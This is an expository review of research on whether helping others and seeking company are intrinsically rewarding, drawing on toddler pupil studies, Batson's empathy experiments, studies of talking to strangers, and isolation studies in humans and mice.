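Someone who only wants a person to be helped should be just as pleased when somebody else provides the help, as in the example of soup for a sick friend. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) looked for this pattern in 36 two-year-olds by measuring their pupils, which widen when a person is aroused, whether the feeling is pleasant or not.

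Each child sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen in the window of a playhouse. On the screen, a man dropped his crayon, or the last can for a tower, and strained to reach it. An eye tracker measured the child's pupils while coloured bubbles played on the screen. The parent then carried the child into the house, where the same man sat reaching for the same object. Twelve children were free to help, and ten of them did so both times. Parents held back the other 24, of whom twelve saw nobody help and twelve saw another adult pick up the object. After a few seconds, the parent carried the child back to the window, and the tracker measured the child's pupils again while the same bubbles played.

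The score was the change in pupil size divided by the original size, so a pupil that widened from 4.00 to 4.44 millimetres would score 0.11. The average score was 0.11 when nobody helped, and 0.04 both when the child helped and when the other adult did. Hepach and colleagues concluded that toddlers don't help mainly to get credit, since a child who wanted credit should have stayed aroused when somebody else got it.

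If they are right, the children help as a means to the other person's welfare, not for the sake of helping. Warneken and Tomasello describe helping for its own sake when they suggest that rewards turn a "self-sufficient activity" into a means. A child could have both motives, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, object that pupils also widen with surprise, attention and mental effort. The children who saw nobody help may have been holding an unfinished event in memory. They may also have wanted to join in with the man, adopted his goal as their own, or wanted to put a fallen object back where it belonged.

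The children's arousal was lower when the man got the crayon or can back, even though he never completed his picture or tower. This counts against the simplest version of the unfinished-event explanation. However, his reach had succeeded, and the children might have wanted to see that finished.

Hepach, Vaish and colleagues tested the explanation about order in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016). Children became more aroused when one adult responded inappropriately to another's need, but not in a version without a social need. In another experiment in the same paper, children with wider pupils were quicker to help. Pletti and colleagues point out a problem with that result. Only six of the twelve objects on the floor were relevant to what the adult was doing. Pupil size predicted how fast children picked up an object whether or not she needed it, and children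 kept collecting objects after they had handed over everything useful. This looks more like a game with the adult than concern for her.

Guilt further complicates the interpretation of children's helping. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, led two- and three-year-olds to believe they had spilled water on somebody's things. The children's arousal subsided if they could repair the damage, but stayed high if another person stepped in first. When children hadn't caused the accident, their arousal also subsided if someone else helped. Pletti and colleagues take this as evidence against altruism, because a child who cared only about the victim wouldn't mind who repaired the damage.

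They are right that concern for the victim can't be the only motive in that situation. But most adults who break a friend's vase want to replace it themselves and still want the friend to have one.

Pletti and colleagues also argue that toddlers often help only after several hints, so the experimenter may be eliciting the behaviour. This applies less to Warneken and Tomasello's children, who gave 78% of their help before the experimenter had looked at or spoken to them. The objection about replication is harder to answer, because each pupil experiment used a new procedure and by 2017 nobody had directly repeated any of the results. Pletti and colleagues propose giving children a chance to interact with the adult without helping. If that calmed them as well as helping did, they probably cared more about having her company than about her welfare.

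### When the partner stops playing

Wanting to join in would be a social motive, and some psychologists think it is the distinctively human one. In 2005 Michael Tomasello and his colleagues argued that human cooperation depends on "a unique motivation to share psychological states with others". In this theory of *shared intentionality*, people form joint goals and attend to things together, while other great apes understand what someone is trying to do but don't make it a joint goal. Collaboration is rewarding in itself, sometimes more so than its results, according to Fernando and colleagues' summary of Tomasello's view.

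Much of the evidence comes from interrupted games. In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) had an adult join in four activities with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young chimpanzees. Some activities were problems that took two to solve, and others were games with no purpose beyond playing. At a set point the adult stopped. Every child tried at least once to get him to start again, for example by gesturing. None of the chimpanzees did, and they had little interest in the games.

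A child may want the partner back only because the game doesn't work without one. Tomasello's laboratory later tested this with children aged 21 and 27 months, using some games that physically required an adult partner and others that didn't. The children encouraged the adult to continue equally often in both kinds of game. They also did so more when she was unable to continue than when she was unwilling, which is hard to explain if they saw her as a tool.

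Choice experiments test more directly whether children value working together. Rekers, Haun and Tomasello (2011) let three-year-olds and chimpanzees choose between pulling a rope alone and pulling with a partner to get the same amount of food. The children preferred to work with the partner, but the chimpanzees showed no such preference.

The contrast with chimpanzees is less certain than the evidence about children, because it rests on only three animals and, as Pika (2008) notes, humans had raised them. *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward, so an interest in helping isn't uniquely human. *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos* (MacLean and Hare, 2013) found that bonobos preferred playing with a person and a toy to playing the same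 game alone, although when the partner was another ape, they preferred to have the toy to themselves.

When a game stops, children gesture at the unresponsive adult even though nobody praises them for it, so learned approval does not explain this behavior well. It might still explain how they came to like joint activities, since Pletti and colleagues note that adults encourage children to take part in shared tasks from early infancy. Collaboration would then be a secondary reward, but the child could still now want it as an end.

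Enjoyment of the activity is an alternative explanation only if the child would enjoy it as much without a partner. People who love duets, for example, love them because they involve playing with another person. The rope experiment suggests that a partner adds something for three-year-olds, but a partner also makes pulling a rope less predictable and more interesting. A fair comparison would need a machine that responded as variably as a child does.

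Even a clear preference for the human partner would not show what the child finds rewarding about her. Kaplan and Hafner (2006), in *The Challenges of Joint Attention*, complain that Tomasello is "relatively elusive" about what the motivation to share consists of. They ask how a brain could recognise that an experience is shared, and what makes joint activity special. As roboticists, they would need an answer before they could build this motivation into a machine.

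Interrupting a game removes both the turn-taking and the shared attention, so a child's protest can't show which of them she misses. If the reward comes from taking turns, a partner who plays well but never looks at her should satisfy her. If it comes from knowing that both are attending to the same thing, that partner should disappoint her, and one who watches with her but does nothing might satisfy her. Fernando and colleagues have tried to write candidate rewards of this kind as formulas for simulated agents.

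## What adults give up for other people

Experimenters can measure how much adults value a social experience by how much money they give up for it, much as they measured how much juice monkeys gave up to see pictures. Suppose a woman can earn three cents by answering a trivia question, or two cents by telling someone her favourite food. If she takes the two cents, telling someone was worth at least a cent to her. If it brought her nothing else, such as a favour, a compliment or a useful reply, she must have valued it at least partly for its own sake.

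It is fairly easy to measure what someone gives up for another person, but much harder to show that they gained nothing else by it. Reputation is usually the hardest benefit to rule out. UCLA Anderson Review describes a survey from which researchers estimated that success that nobody else knows about matters to people at most 19.3% as much as success in the eyes of others. On average, respondents would have accepted a real grade one point lower if other people believed it was one point higher. The exact figure means little, because respondents had nothing at stake and some of their answers were guesses about what most people would prefer. But even if the figure is far too low, someone who gives up a few cents in a laboratory may do so because the experimenter's good opinion is worth more to them than the money.

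People often give more to members of their own group, and the cause may not be social. *Interpersonal Uncertainty* (2024) proposes that givers are avoiding risk. A giver doesn't know how much a recipient will value a gift, but she is probably more confident about people who share her hobbies, politics or religion, so she will favour them if she dislikes risk. Participants showed the same favouritism when they made non-social choices with the same uncertainty. This doesn't explain why people give anything away, but it means that giving more to one person than to another isn't proof of caring more about that person.

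### Paying to talk about oneself

The best-known experiments of this kind are in Tamir and Mitchell's *Disclosing information about the self is intrinsically rewarding* (2012). Participants chose between answering questions about their own likes and dislikes, questions about Barack Obama's, and factual trivia. Each question paid between one and four cents, according to Scientific American's *Our Own Words Enchant Us*. Participants often took less money to answer a question about themselves.

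*Study Protocol*, a plan for research on adolescent girls, measures the value of sharing in the same way as the monkey experiments did. A girl can share an answer with her best friend or keep it private, and each option pays two to four pennies. If she chooses the two equally often when sharing pays two pennies and privacy pays three, sharing is worth a penny to her.

Tamir told ABC News, in *Here's Your Brain When You Brag* (2012), that her participants would pay "about a penny" to talk about themselves. That is about a quarter of a four-cent payment, but people may be careless with pennies, so the result is better evidence that people have this preference than that the preference is strong.

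Talking about oneself combines two activities, thinking about oneself and telling someone else. Tamir and Mitchell separated the two in further studies, in which participants answered questions about themselves or somebody else and either kept their answers private or shared them with a friend. Participants gave up money to think about themselves even without an audience, and they placed a separate value on sharing. HealthDay's *Self-Disclosure Linked to Activation of Reward in Brain* quotes Tamir and Mitchell as writing that the effects of introspection "were magnified by knowledge that one's thoughts would be communicated".

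So part of the penny people gave up had nothing to do with other people. The comparison between private and shared answers matters most here because only the audience differs. The extra value of sharing depends on somebody else, but it could still come from hoping to win the friend's approval, for example by amusing or impressing them.

*Informing others is associated with behavioral and neural signatures of value* describes a later attempt to exclude such benefits. People gave up money to pass on information even when this neither improved their reputation nor materially benefited the recipient. Even someone who learned to do this because informing people usually earns thanks is now doing it for its own sake, unless she mistakenly expects thanks here too.

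*Beautiful friendship* found that participants felt better when they shared an emotional experience with a friend than when they did not, even though the friend sent no signals back. Delgado, Fareri and Chang (2023), in *Characterizing the mechanisms of social connection*, report that people would pay more to relive a happy social memory, such as celebrating with friends, than a happy non-social one, such as getting a good grade. Reputation is a weak explanation for this preference, because reliving a memory can't make the friends in it think better of the person remembering. However, memories of parties may simply be richer than memories of grades.

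Tamir and Mitchell also scanned people's brains. According to an NEJM summary for doctors, 78 participants had more activity in the nucleus accumbens when they gave their own opinions than when they judged other people's. Another 117 alternated between describing their own personality and someone else's, such as the US president's. Tamir told a radio programme by AAAS, the American science society, that the response was most robust when people answered questions about themselves and shared the answers. That fits the choices people made, but the nucleus accumbens also responds to money, so its activity can't show that they wanted an audience for its own sake.

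### Liked, wanted and reinforcing

People enjoy many things they don't have to pay for, so willingness to pay is only one possible test of whether something is rewarding. In *Sensitivity to intrinsic rewards is domain general and related to mental health*, Blain, Pinhorn and Sharot (2023) tested for liking, wanting and reinforcement, which match the three effects in Báez-Mendoza and Schultz's definition of a reward. They ran three online experiments, with 132, 171 and 180 participants, and compared each supposed reward with an alternative.

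| Type | Reward | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual | A landscape | A wall |
| Cognitive | A trivia fact | A random string of letters |
| Social | News that another participant shares one's preference | News that the other participant disagrees |
| Monetary | A coin that signals a bonus | No coin |
| Neutral | Vertical lines | Horizontal lines |

The experiments measured liking by having participants rate each block of five trials after seeing it. To measure wanting, the first two experiments had participants rate how much they would prefer ten more trials of the reward to ten of its alternative, and then showed them what they had chosen. The third had them make 15 separate choices. To measure reinforcement, the experiments had participants choose between two abstract shapes, one of which led to the reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. Anyone who found the reward reinforcing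 should have come to choose the 75% shape more often. Landscapes, facts, agreement and money passed all three tests, while the lines passed none.

Only one of these rewards was social, and it was minimal, a message that a stranger had the same preference. The tests of wanting and reinforcement also compared agreement only with disagreement. Participants who chose agreement may have enjoyed it or may just have disliked being contradicted, as the mice who chose the company bedding may have been avoiding isolation. Participants did like agreement more than they liked walls or random letters, which is some evidence that they enjoyed it.

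Money also passed all three tests, so passing them shows that something is rewarding, but not that it is intrinsically rewarding. Blain and colleagues call a stimulus intrinsically rewarding if people enjoy it even without a clear goal, and they explicitly distinguish this from intrinsic motivation. Agreement could still serve a goal, since it reassures people that their taste is normal.

The experiments also tested whether people who respond strongly to one reward respond strongly to others. A single factor accounted for about 40% of the differences between people in their responses to rewards, including money. People who enjoyed landscapes therefore also tended to enjoy agreement. Agreement evidently has something in common with other pleasures, but someone could enjoy both friends and sunsets more than other people do and still want them for different reasons.

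### Conversations on trains

A test based on people's choices can also miss a reward if they wrongly expect not to enjoy it. In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, Epley and Schroeder (2014) ran ten experiments on people who sit near strangers on trains and buses, in cabs and in waiting rooms. For one, they recruited more than 100 train commuters in Homewood, Illinois, according to Discover's *You'd Be Happier If You Talked to Strangers More Often*. They asked some to talk to a stranger, some to sit alone, and some to do whatever they normally did. A separate group only predicted how each journey would feel, according to Scientific American.

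The people making predictions expected talking to be the least pleasant option, but the commuters who had to talk reported the most pleasant journeys. *The surprising benefits of talking to strangers*, the researchers' own account for the BBC, reports that commuters guessed about 40% of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk, yet everyone who tried found a willing partner. The pleasure didn't seem to depend on personality or on who started the conversation. The Psychologist notes that introverts enjoyed talking as much as extraverts, and Discover reports that in the waiting room, the strangers who were approached were also happier for the conversation.

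*Hello, stranger?* (Schroeder, Lyons and Epley, 2021) repeated the train experiment with 383 commuters in and around London. This time each person gave both a prediction and a report. The researchers combined ratings of happiness, sadness and pleasantness into a score from −3 to 3, where 0 meant a normal commute.

| Instruction | Expected score | Reported score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
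| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do as usual | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Talking was again the most pleasant option, but the Londoners expected it to be and underestimated it only slightly, so the main misprediction from Chicago had disappeared. The researchers had accidentally changed the wording. The Chicago commuters imagined *trying* to have a conversation, whereas the Londoners imagined actually having one. In a follow-up with 148 commuters, those who imagined having a conversation predicted a score of 1.00, and those who imagined trying to have one predicted 0.48, which was not reliably better than sitting alone. People seem to expect a decent conversation but worry that the stranger won't want one.

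Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commuter values a conversation at 1 and a rebuff at −1, and thinks 40% of passengers would talk to her. She expects starting a conversation to be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, so she keeps quiet. If nearly everyone would talk, it is actually worth almost 1. She can be right about how much she likes conversation and still not start one because she underestimates how many people would talk to her.

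The commuter's gap between wanting and liking differs from that of the man who keeps checking his phone, who knows how little joy to expect. It comes largely from a mistaken belief about other people, which better information could correct. Experience may help a little. Londoners in the conversation group rated their chance of talking to someone the next day at 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.58 for those who had commuted as usual. So even after a pleasant conversation, most didn't expect to seek another.

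The London result has some weaknesses. About 11% of the people assigned to talk dropped out after hearing the instructions, compared with about 1% of those assigned to sit alone, so the remaining talkers may have been keener on company. But Schroeder and colleagues counted everyone left in the talking group, including the 22% who never spoke to anybody, which probably made talking look less pleasant than it was. They also mention a study by Quoidbach and colleagues (2019) in which people felt less happy among strangers than they had earlier, though the study couldn't distinguish talking to strangers from sitting near them, as in a doctor's waiting room. Findings about a single chat also may not apply to regular commuters, who, as The Psychologist points out, may fear having to talk to the same person every morning.

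The commuters' enjoyment of their conversations doesn't show that they sought company as an end. They talked because a researcher asked them to and gave them a gift card. They may have enjoyed the relief from boredom or the chance to learn something rather than the company itself, and the talkers did report learning more than the others. The experiments are good evidence that people like talking to strangers more than their behaviour suggests. They also show that someone's unwillingness to seek company, or to pay for it, is poor evidence that they wouldn't enjoy it.

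### Taking someone else's electric shocks

*Equitable decision making is associated with neural markers of intrinsic value* (2011) observes that people often share resources at their own expense even without social pressure, which is hard to explain if people are generous only to avoid disapproval. It proposes that they may value an ideal such as equality. Giving money away is therefore weaker evidence that people care about others than it might seem, because someone could split ten dollars evenly out of a liking for fairness without caring about the other person.

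Daniel Batson's escape experiments test whether people want a particular person's suffering to end. He hypothesized that *empathy*, his term for feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need, produces an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. The rival view was that people help in order to relieve their own discomfort at watching someone suffer.

The two motives predict different behaviour when it is easy to leave. A person who only wants to stop feeling upset can walk away. But walking away doesn't end the victim's suffering, so a person who wants it to end should help even when she could easily leave.

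In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch a recording of a young woman called Elaine, which was presented as live television. Elaine received electric shocks while working on a task, and she reacted badly to them. She explained that a horse had thrown her onto an electric fence when she was a child. The experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

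To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told some students that they would have to watch only the first two of Elaine's ten trials, and told others that they would have to watch them all. These are the shares who offered to swap:

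| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, most students helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, as the rival view predicts. When she seemed similar, almost everyone helped, whether or not they could easily leave. Each group had only 11 students, so 91% means ten people and 18% means two, but the difference is still very large.

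Similarity could affect more than empathy, since people may like others who resemble them. A second experiment in the same paper therefore used a fake drug. Some students believed the drug was causing their feelings of warmth, so they interpreted their remaining reaction to Elaine as distress. Others believed it was causing their unease, so they interpreted their remaining reaction as empathy. When they could easily leave, 33% of the distressed students and 83% of the empathic ones offered to help.

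### Other reasons to help Elaine

Someone who refuses to help can leave the room to avoid seeing the other person suffer, but may still face other unpleasant consequences. An empathic student might expect to feel ashamed or to lie awake thinking about Elaine. Critics proposed several benefits of helping, such as avoiding these feelings, and researchers tested them one at a time.

People might help others to avoid disapproval. To test this, Jim Fultz and colleagues (1986) let participants decide in private whether to spend time with a lonely young woman, so nobody would know if they refused. Those who felt more empathy still offered more help. People might also help so that memories of the person in need don't trouble them later. Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) led some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person, and empathy increased helping among those participants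 too.

Empathic people seem to want the other person to be relieved, not just the satisfaction of being the one who helps. In 1988 Batson's group told participants that they might be able to spare someone electric shocks, then told some of them that the shocks had been cancelled anyway. Participants high in empathy felt just as pleased when the relief came without their help as when they provided it. Two-year-olds' pupils suggested the same when another adult picked up the crayon, but Batson's participants could also say how they felt.

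Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) raised a more serious objection, arguing that empathy makes people sad and that helping reliably cheers them up, while leaving doesn't. In one experiment, they gave participants a fake drug and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so participants had no reason to expect helping to improve it. Empathic participants then helped no more than others. Batson and colleagues (1989) replied with an experiment in which some participants expected to watch a cheerful film whether they helped or not. If empathic participants helped only to improve their mood, they should have helped less when they expected the film to do so. Empathy still increased helping. The results may conflict because of the procedures, since talk of a mood-fixing drug could have distracted people from the victim. Relief from sadness probably explains some empathic helping,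 but it does not explain the result of the film experiment.

In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues offered a new explanation based on *oneness*, a sense that oneself and the other person overlap. A helper who sees part of herself in the victim is partly helping herself. They asked students to imagine a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble, and to show their oneness with that person by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Once the researchers accounted for oneness, empathy no longer predicted how much help the students said they would give.

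Those students reported what they would do in an imagined situation. Batson and colleagues (1997) gave participants a chance to help a student they believed was real, who attended either their own university or a rival one. Empathy increased helping in both cases, and measures of merging did not explain the increase. The idea of merging also has a conceptual problem. A man who feels at one with his wife gives her an aspirin when she has a headache instead of taking it himself, so he must be distinguishing her pain from his own. Closeness may explain why he cares so much about her headache without making his concern a concern for himself.

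No single private benefit has explained all of these results. An egoist can still combine several, or suggest that each experiment removed one benefit and left another, so the philosophical dispute isn't over. The experiments were also small by today's standards and relied heavily on American students. But an egoist has to explain why people would take shocks for someone when they could leave, and why empathic people are just as pleased when somebody else brings the relief. The simpler explanation is that some of them wanted the other person to be all right.

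That desire doesn't require any interest in the person's company. The students in the 1981 experiment knew Elaine only from a screen and a questionnaire, and taking her place would have done little to help them get to know her.

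## What isolation does to the desire for company

Researchers study the desire for company, apart from concern for anyone's welfare, by taking company away and seeing whether the desire grows, as hunger does without food. In mice and people it generally does, at least at first.

### The need to belong

In 1995 the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that everyone has a *need to belong*. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025) gives their definition as a drive to form and maintain "at least a minimum quantity of lasting, positive, and significant interpersonal relationships". Baumeister and Leary thought meeting this need required both frequent, pleasant contact and a stable bond in which people care about each other. The need would therefore not be fully met for someone who chats with different strangers every day but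 has no lasting bond with them, or for a couple who live on different continents and have little contact.

Baumeister and Leary gave nine criteria for calling a motive fundamental. It should operate in all but the worst conditions, affect people's emotions and direct their thinking. It should lead people to try to satisfy it, and they should suffer, for example in their health, if they can't. It should apply to everyone, influence many kinds of behaviour and have effects beyond immediate psychological functioning. It should also not derive from another motive.

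Their evidence came from earlier research. Strangers form bonds quickly, even when an experimenter groups them arbitrarily, and people resist ending relationships, even temporary ones. People without close relationships also tend to have worse health, but illness can make relationships harder to keep, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Two of the patterns resemble hunger, in that people who lose one relationship can partly replace it with another, and people who already have enough close relationships are less keen to form new ones.

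The last criterion is the hardest to meet. Harlow's experiments with monkeys are evidence against deriving the desire for company from hunger, but it might still derive from a need for comfort. A motive can also be fundamental without being intrinsic, since hunger meets nearly all of the criteria for a fundamental motive.

### A set point for company

Gillian Matthews and Kay Tye, neuroscientists who study isolation in mice, proposed in 2019 that the brain regulates company much as it regulates food and water. Their model of *social homeostasis* works in four steps:

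1. A detector measures how much contact the animal is getting, and how good it is.
2. A control centre compares the result with a set point.
3. If there is too little contact, the difference produces an error signal.
4. The error signal triggers corrective behaviour, such as approaching others, and fades as contact returns.

Suppose, for illustration, that a woman's set point is five hours of company a day. After a day with two hours, her error is 5 − 2 = 3 hours, and she rings a friend. After a day with five hours, the error is zero and she is happy to read alone. Set points can differ between people, so the same quiet weekend may leave one person lonely and another content. Researchers have programmed simulated agents with rewards of this kind.

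The model predicts that after a short period alone, an animal will seek company and interact more than usual when it finds some. Long isolation should have different effects. Matthews and Tye speculated that loneliness harms health because the corrective system stays active for too long. In 2021, Tye and two other colleagues added that the set point may fall. If the woman's set point fell to one hour, five hours with her old friends would exceed it by four hours, and she might avoid them or snap at them.

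*Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of animal research, reports that isolation has similar effects on behaviour whether it lasts an hour or a week, and that the effects of long isolation take at least two weeks to appear. Researchers don't agree on where short isolation ends. The review counts isolation of under one week as short and over two weeks as long. It suggests that the line could instead be drawn, for each species, where animals switch from friendly to hostile behaviour, but then nobody could test whether long isolation makes animals hostile, because isolation would count as long only once it had done so.

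A falling set point can't fully explain chronic loneliness in people. Someone whose set point had fallen to match how little company she had would no longer want more, so she wouldn't be lonely.

The set point is also hard to measure. Researchers can measure how concentrated an animal's blood is without watching it drink, but they usually have to infer its social set point from the behaviour they are trying to explain. If rats that live in groups still press a lever for a partner, researchers can say that their set point is high, and if the rats don't press, that it is low, so the model needs an independent measure of what the detector detects.

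### Ten hours alone

Tomova and colleagues (2020) compared isolation with hunger in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 40 each took part on three days. They spent ten hours alone on one day, had nothing but water for ten hours on another, and had an ordinary day for comparison. The order of the days varied.

Participants handed over their phones and laptops and stayed alone in a room with an armchair, a desk and a fridge full of food. They could read, do puzzles or play games such as Tetris, but the researchers didn't allow fiction, email or anything else with social content.

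Every two hours, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100. By evening, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than in the morning. The desire for company averaged 66 after isolation, while the desire for food averaged 80 after fasting. The ratings for company also varied more from person to person.

At the end of each day, the researchers scanned participants' brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers. The researchers focused mainly on two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, which respond when people crave food or drugs. These areas are small and hard to scan, so the researchers located them both by anatomy and by finding the parts of the midbrain that responded most to new images and possible winnings.

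| Comparison | Response to food pictures | Response to social pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fasting against isolation, area located by anatomy | Higher after fasting | No reliable difference |
| Fasting against isolation, area located by response | Higher after fasting | Higher after isolation |
| Deprivation against an ordinary day, either method | No reliable increase after fasting | No reliable increase after isolation |

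The similarity to hunger therefore depends on how researchers locate the area and which days they compare. The response to food pictures was reliably lower after isolation than on the ordinary day. Tomova and colleagues suggest that deprivation may narrow motivation to whatever is missing. But the isolated participants had a fridge nearby all day, so they may have been fuller than usual. The response to social pictures also fell after fasting, but too little to be reliable.

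Other analyses partly supported the comparison with hunger. People who reported more desire for company on the evening questionnaire had stronger midbrain responses to social pictures (a correlation of 0.36), although the ratings they gave inside the scanner were almost unrelated to those responses (0.05). The pattern of midbrain activity for social pictures after isolation was also more like the pattern for food after fasting than the one for food on an ordinary day. A program trained to distinguish food from flowers in the fasting scans could distinguish social pictures from flowers after isolation 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well on the ordinary day, at 53%, so this result is little evidence of an effect of isolation.

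Tomova and colleagues acknowledge that they measured craving with pictures and ratings, without requiring anyone to give up money or effort for company. Their sample was small and mostly students. They excluded people who lived alone, felt lonely or had few friends, so every participant lived with someone. Participants also knew when the isolation would end. Some of the discomfort may have been boredom, since losing a phone for a day removes entertainment as well as contact with other people. A day in the same room with a quiet companion would help separate boredom from loneliness.

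A later experiment, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* (2023), also found that the desire for company grows during isolation, by about 2.3 points an hour, compared with about 9.4 points an hour for hunger without food. Isolation didn't make participants hungrier, and hunger didn't make them lonelier, so these ratings reflect more than general discomfort.

Isolation may still increase the desire for other rewards. In a 2025 experiment by Tomova, Emily Towner and colleagues, teenagers aged 16 to 19 became keener both to look at pictures of people socialising and to play games for money after about four hours alone. That fits poorly with the idea that deprivation narrows motivation, at least at that age.

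In the 2020 experiment, adults who were already lonelier wanted company less after their day alone than the others did, and their midbrains responded less to social pictures. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, a review, takes this as evidence that motivation changes when isolation becomes chronic loneliness. But people whose reward system responds weakly might also be more likely to become lonely. The lonelier participants also responded less to food pictures on the ordinary day, which makes this explanation more plausible.

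### Switching loneliness on and off

Researchers can activate or silence particular cells in mice and see whether the desire for company changes. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* (2016), Matthews and colleagues found that a short period alone changed the connections onto a group of dopamine cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus. When an isolated mouse first met another mouse, these cells responded more strongly than in mice that had been living in groups. Activating the cells increased the preference for company even in the group-living mice.

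In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) describe a system that matches the model more fully. Working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, they separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. The mice interacted more the longer they had been alone, up to a point after which further days made no difference. After five days apart, an hour together was enough to satisfy them. Isolation didn't make them more interested in objects. The effect varied greatly between strains and was weak in BALB mice, which had also shown almost no preference for bedding previously paired with company.

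The researchers then recorded from cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, a region that also helps control hunger and thirst. One group of cells, which they call isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as it had company. Activating these cells made mice living in groups seek more contact afterwards, and longer activation had a larger effect. The mice also avoided places where the cells had been activated, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. Silencing the cells reduced the desire for contact after isolation.

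Other cells, the reunion neurons, became active when mice had company. Many of them connect directly to the isolation neurons and can inhibit them. Activating the reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less contact, and mice preferred places where researchers activated these neurons. But silencing them did not make mice seek more contact, so either the researchers missed some of the cells or mice have other ways of becoming satisfied.

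Mice seem to rely on touch to detect company. When a divider with holes let mice hear and smell their sisters but not touch them, they wanted contact afterwards as much as if they had been completely alone. Liu and colleagues then used an idea from Harlow, giving isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth. Running through it 30 times reduced the mice's interest in one another afterwards, while running through a bare tunnel did not. Soft cloth also reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons.

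A piece of cloth can partly satisfy a mouse's desire for company. The mouse may have wanted only touch, but the cloth's effect doesn't prove it, just as saccharin's ability to satisfy a taste for sugar doesn't prove that animals have no interest in food. A brain has to detect company by some sign, and an experimenter who knows the sign can fake it. The cells also responded more strongly when a mouse was reunited with a sister than when it met an unfamiliar female, so touch may not be the only thing that matters, unless the mice touched strangers less.

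The effect of isolation on appetite is less clear. Liu and colleagues' mice lost weight when they were alone, and activating the connections from their isolation neurons to a region that controls appetite made them eat less. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, by contrast, isolated mice ate more, and the mice that ate the most went on to show the strongest preference for company. Isolation can apparently make an animal want things besides company, as with the teenagers who wanted to win money.

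### Wanting a friend or wanting relief

If the desire for company works like hunger, it is internal, because the error signal arises in the brain. It is probably also primary, since mice have cells specialised for it, but the mice studied had grown up with others, so early experience could have shaped the circuit. The desire is extrinsic by Berlyne's criterion, because it depends on one particular quantity, contact. These classifications do not show whether anyone seeks company as an end.

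The error signal explains *when* a lonely person wants company, but she may want the company itself, not only for the signal to stop. If a man takes an appetite suppressant and stops wanting his dinner, that doesn't show he only ever wanted dinner to get rid of his hunger. Similarly, silencing a mouse's isolation neurons reduces its desire for company but doesn't show what that desire was for.

A better test would be to offer a lonely person a choice between a visit from a friend and a harmless pill that would end her loneliness for the evening. If she is just as happy with the pill, she wanted relief. If she still prefers the visit, she wanted the company itself or some other benefit the pill doesn't provide.

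A set point for hours of contact also can't explain why the woman who rings her friend on Sunday wants *this* friend, because any tolerable companion would bring her closer to the set point. But she may want company because she has been alone all week, and choose this friend because she is fond of her, just as a hungry man can want food and also want his mother's cooking.

### Whether a "need" explains anything

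*Reward Learning in a Social World* (2025), a textbook chapter, describes people as "driven by a fundamental need to belong". Murayama and Jach object to this kind of explanation. Psychologists observe that people make friends, keep them, pay special attention to faces and feel hurt by rejection, and they attribute all of this to a need to belong without saying what the need consists of or how it produces the behaviour. The need is a black box, and naming it can make people think they have already explained the behaviour.

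Murayama and Jach's main worry about such explanations is that psychologists can't tell where one need ends and another begins. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves exam results has to decide whether to control for self-esteem. Controlling for it makes no sense if self-esteem is part of the need, but the need isn't defined precisely enough to tell whether it is. They don't object that such explanations are circular, and they accept that a need can predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

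Murayama and Jach would prefer to describe the processes that produce the behaviour. An agent might notice gaps in its knowledge, find it rewarding to fill them, and discover new gaps as it learns more. It would keep exploring and learning as if it had a need for competence, although no part of it represents such a need. The need to belong might emerge in a similar way. People may stay in a group because its members keep giving them small social rewards, without any general drive to belong. Murayama and Jach call this a thinking exercise, "not even a hypothesis", and admit that the social rewards would still need explaining. That is a large omission, because anyone who asks why people want to belong will also ask why a friendly word is rewarding.

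Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, replies that high-level motives are real causes, even if we can break them down into smaller processes. This seems right, since an engine still moves a car after a mechanic has explained the pistons. But someone who knows only that the car has "a power to move" can't repair it, and Murayama and Jach object to explanations of that kind.

Custers, Eitam and Higgins (2025) argue that the critique overlooks classic theories and that researchers have already begun to study the underlying mechanisms. Murayama and Jach answer that many of these theories describe what a system does but not how. They use multiplication as an analogy. We can know that a system multiplies without knowing whether it adds the same number repeatedly or uses a quicker method. We could find out by timing it, because repeated addition takes longer when the multiplier is larger.

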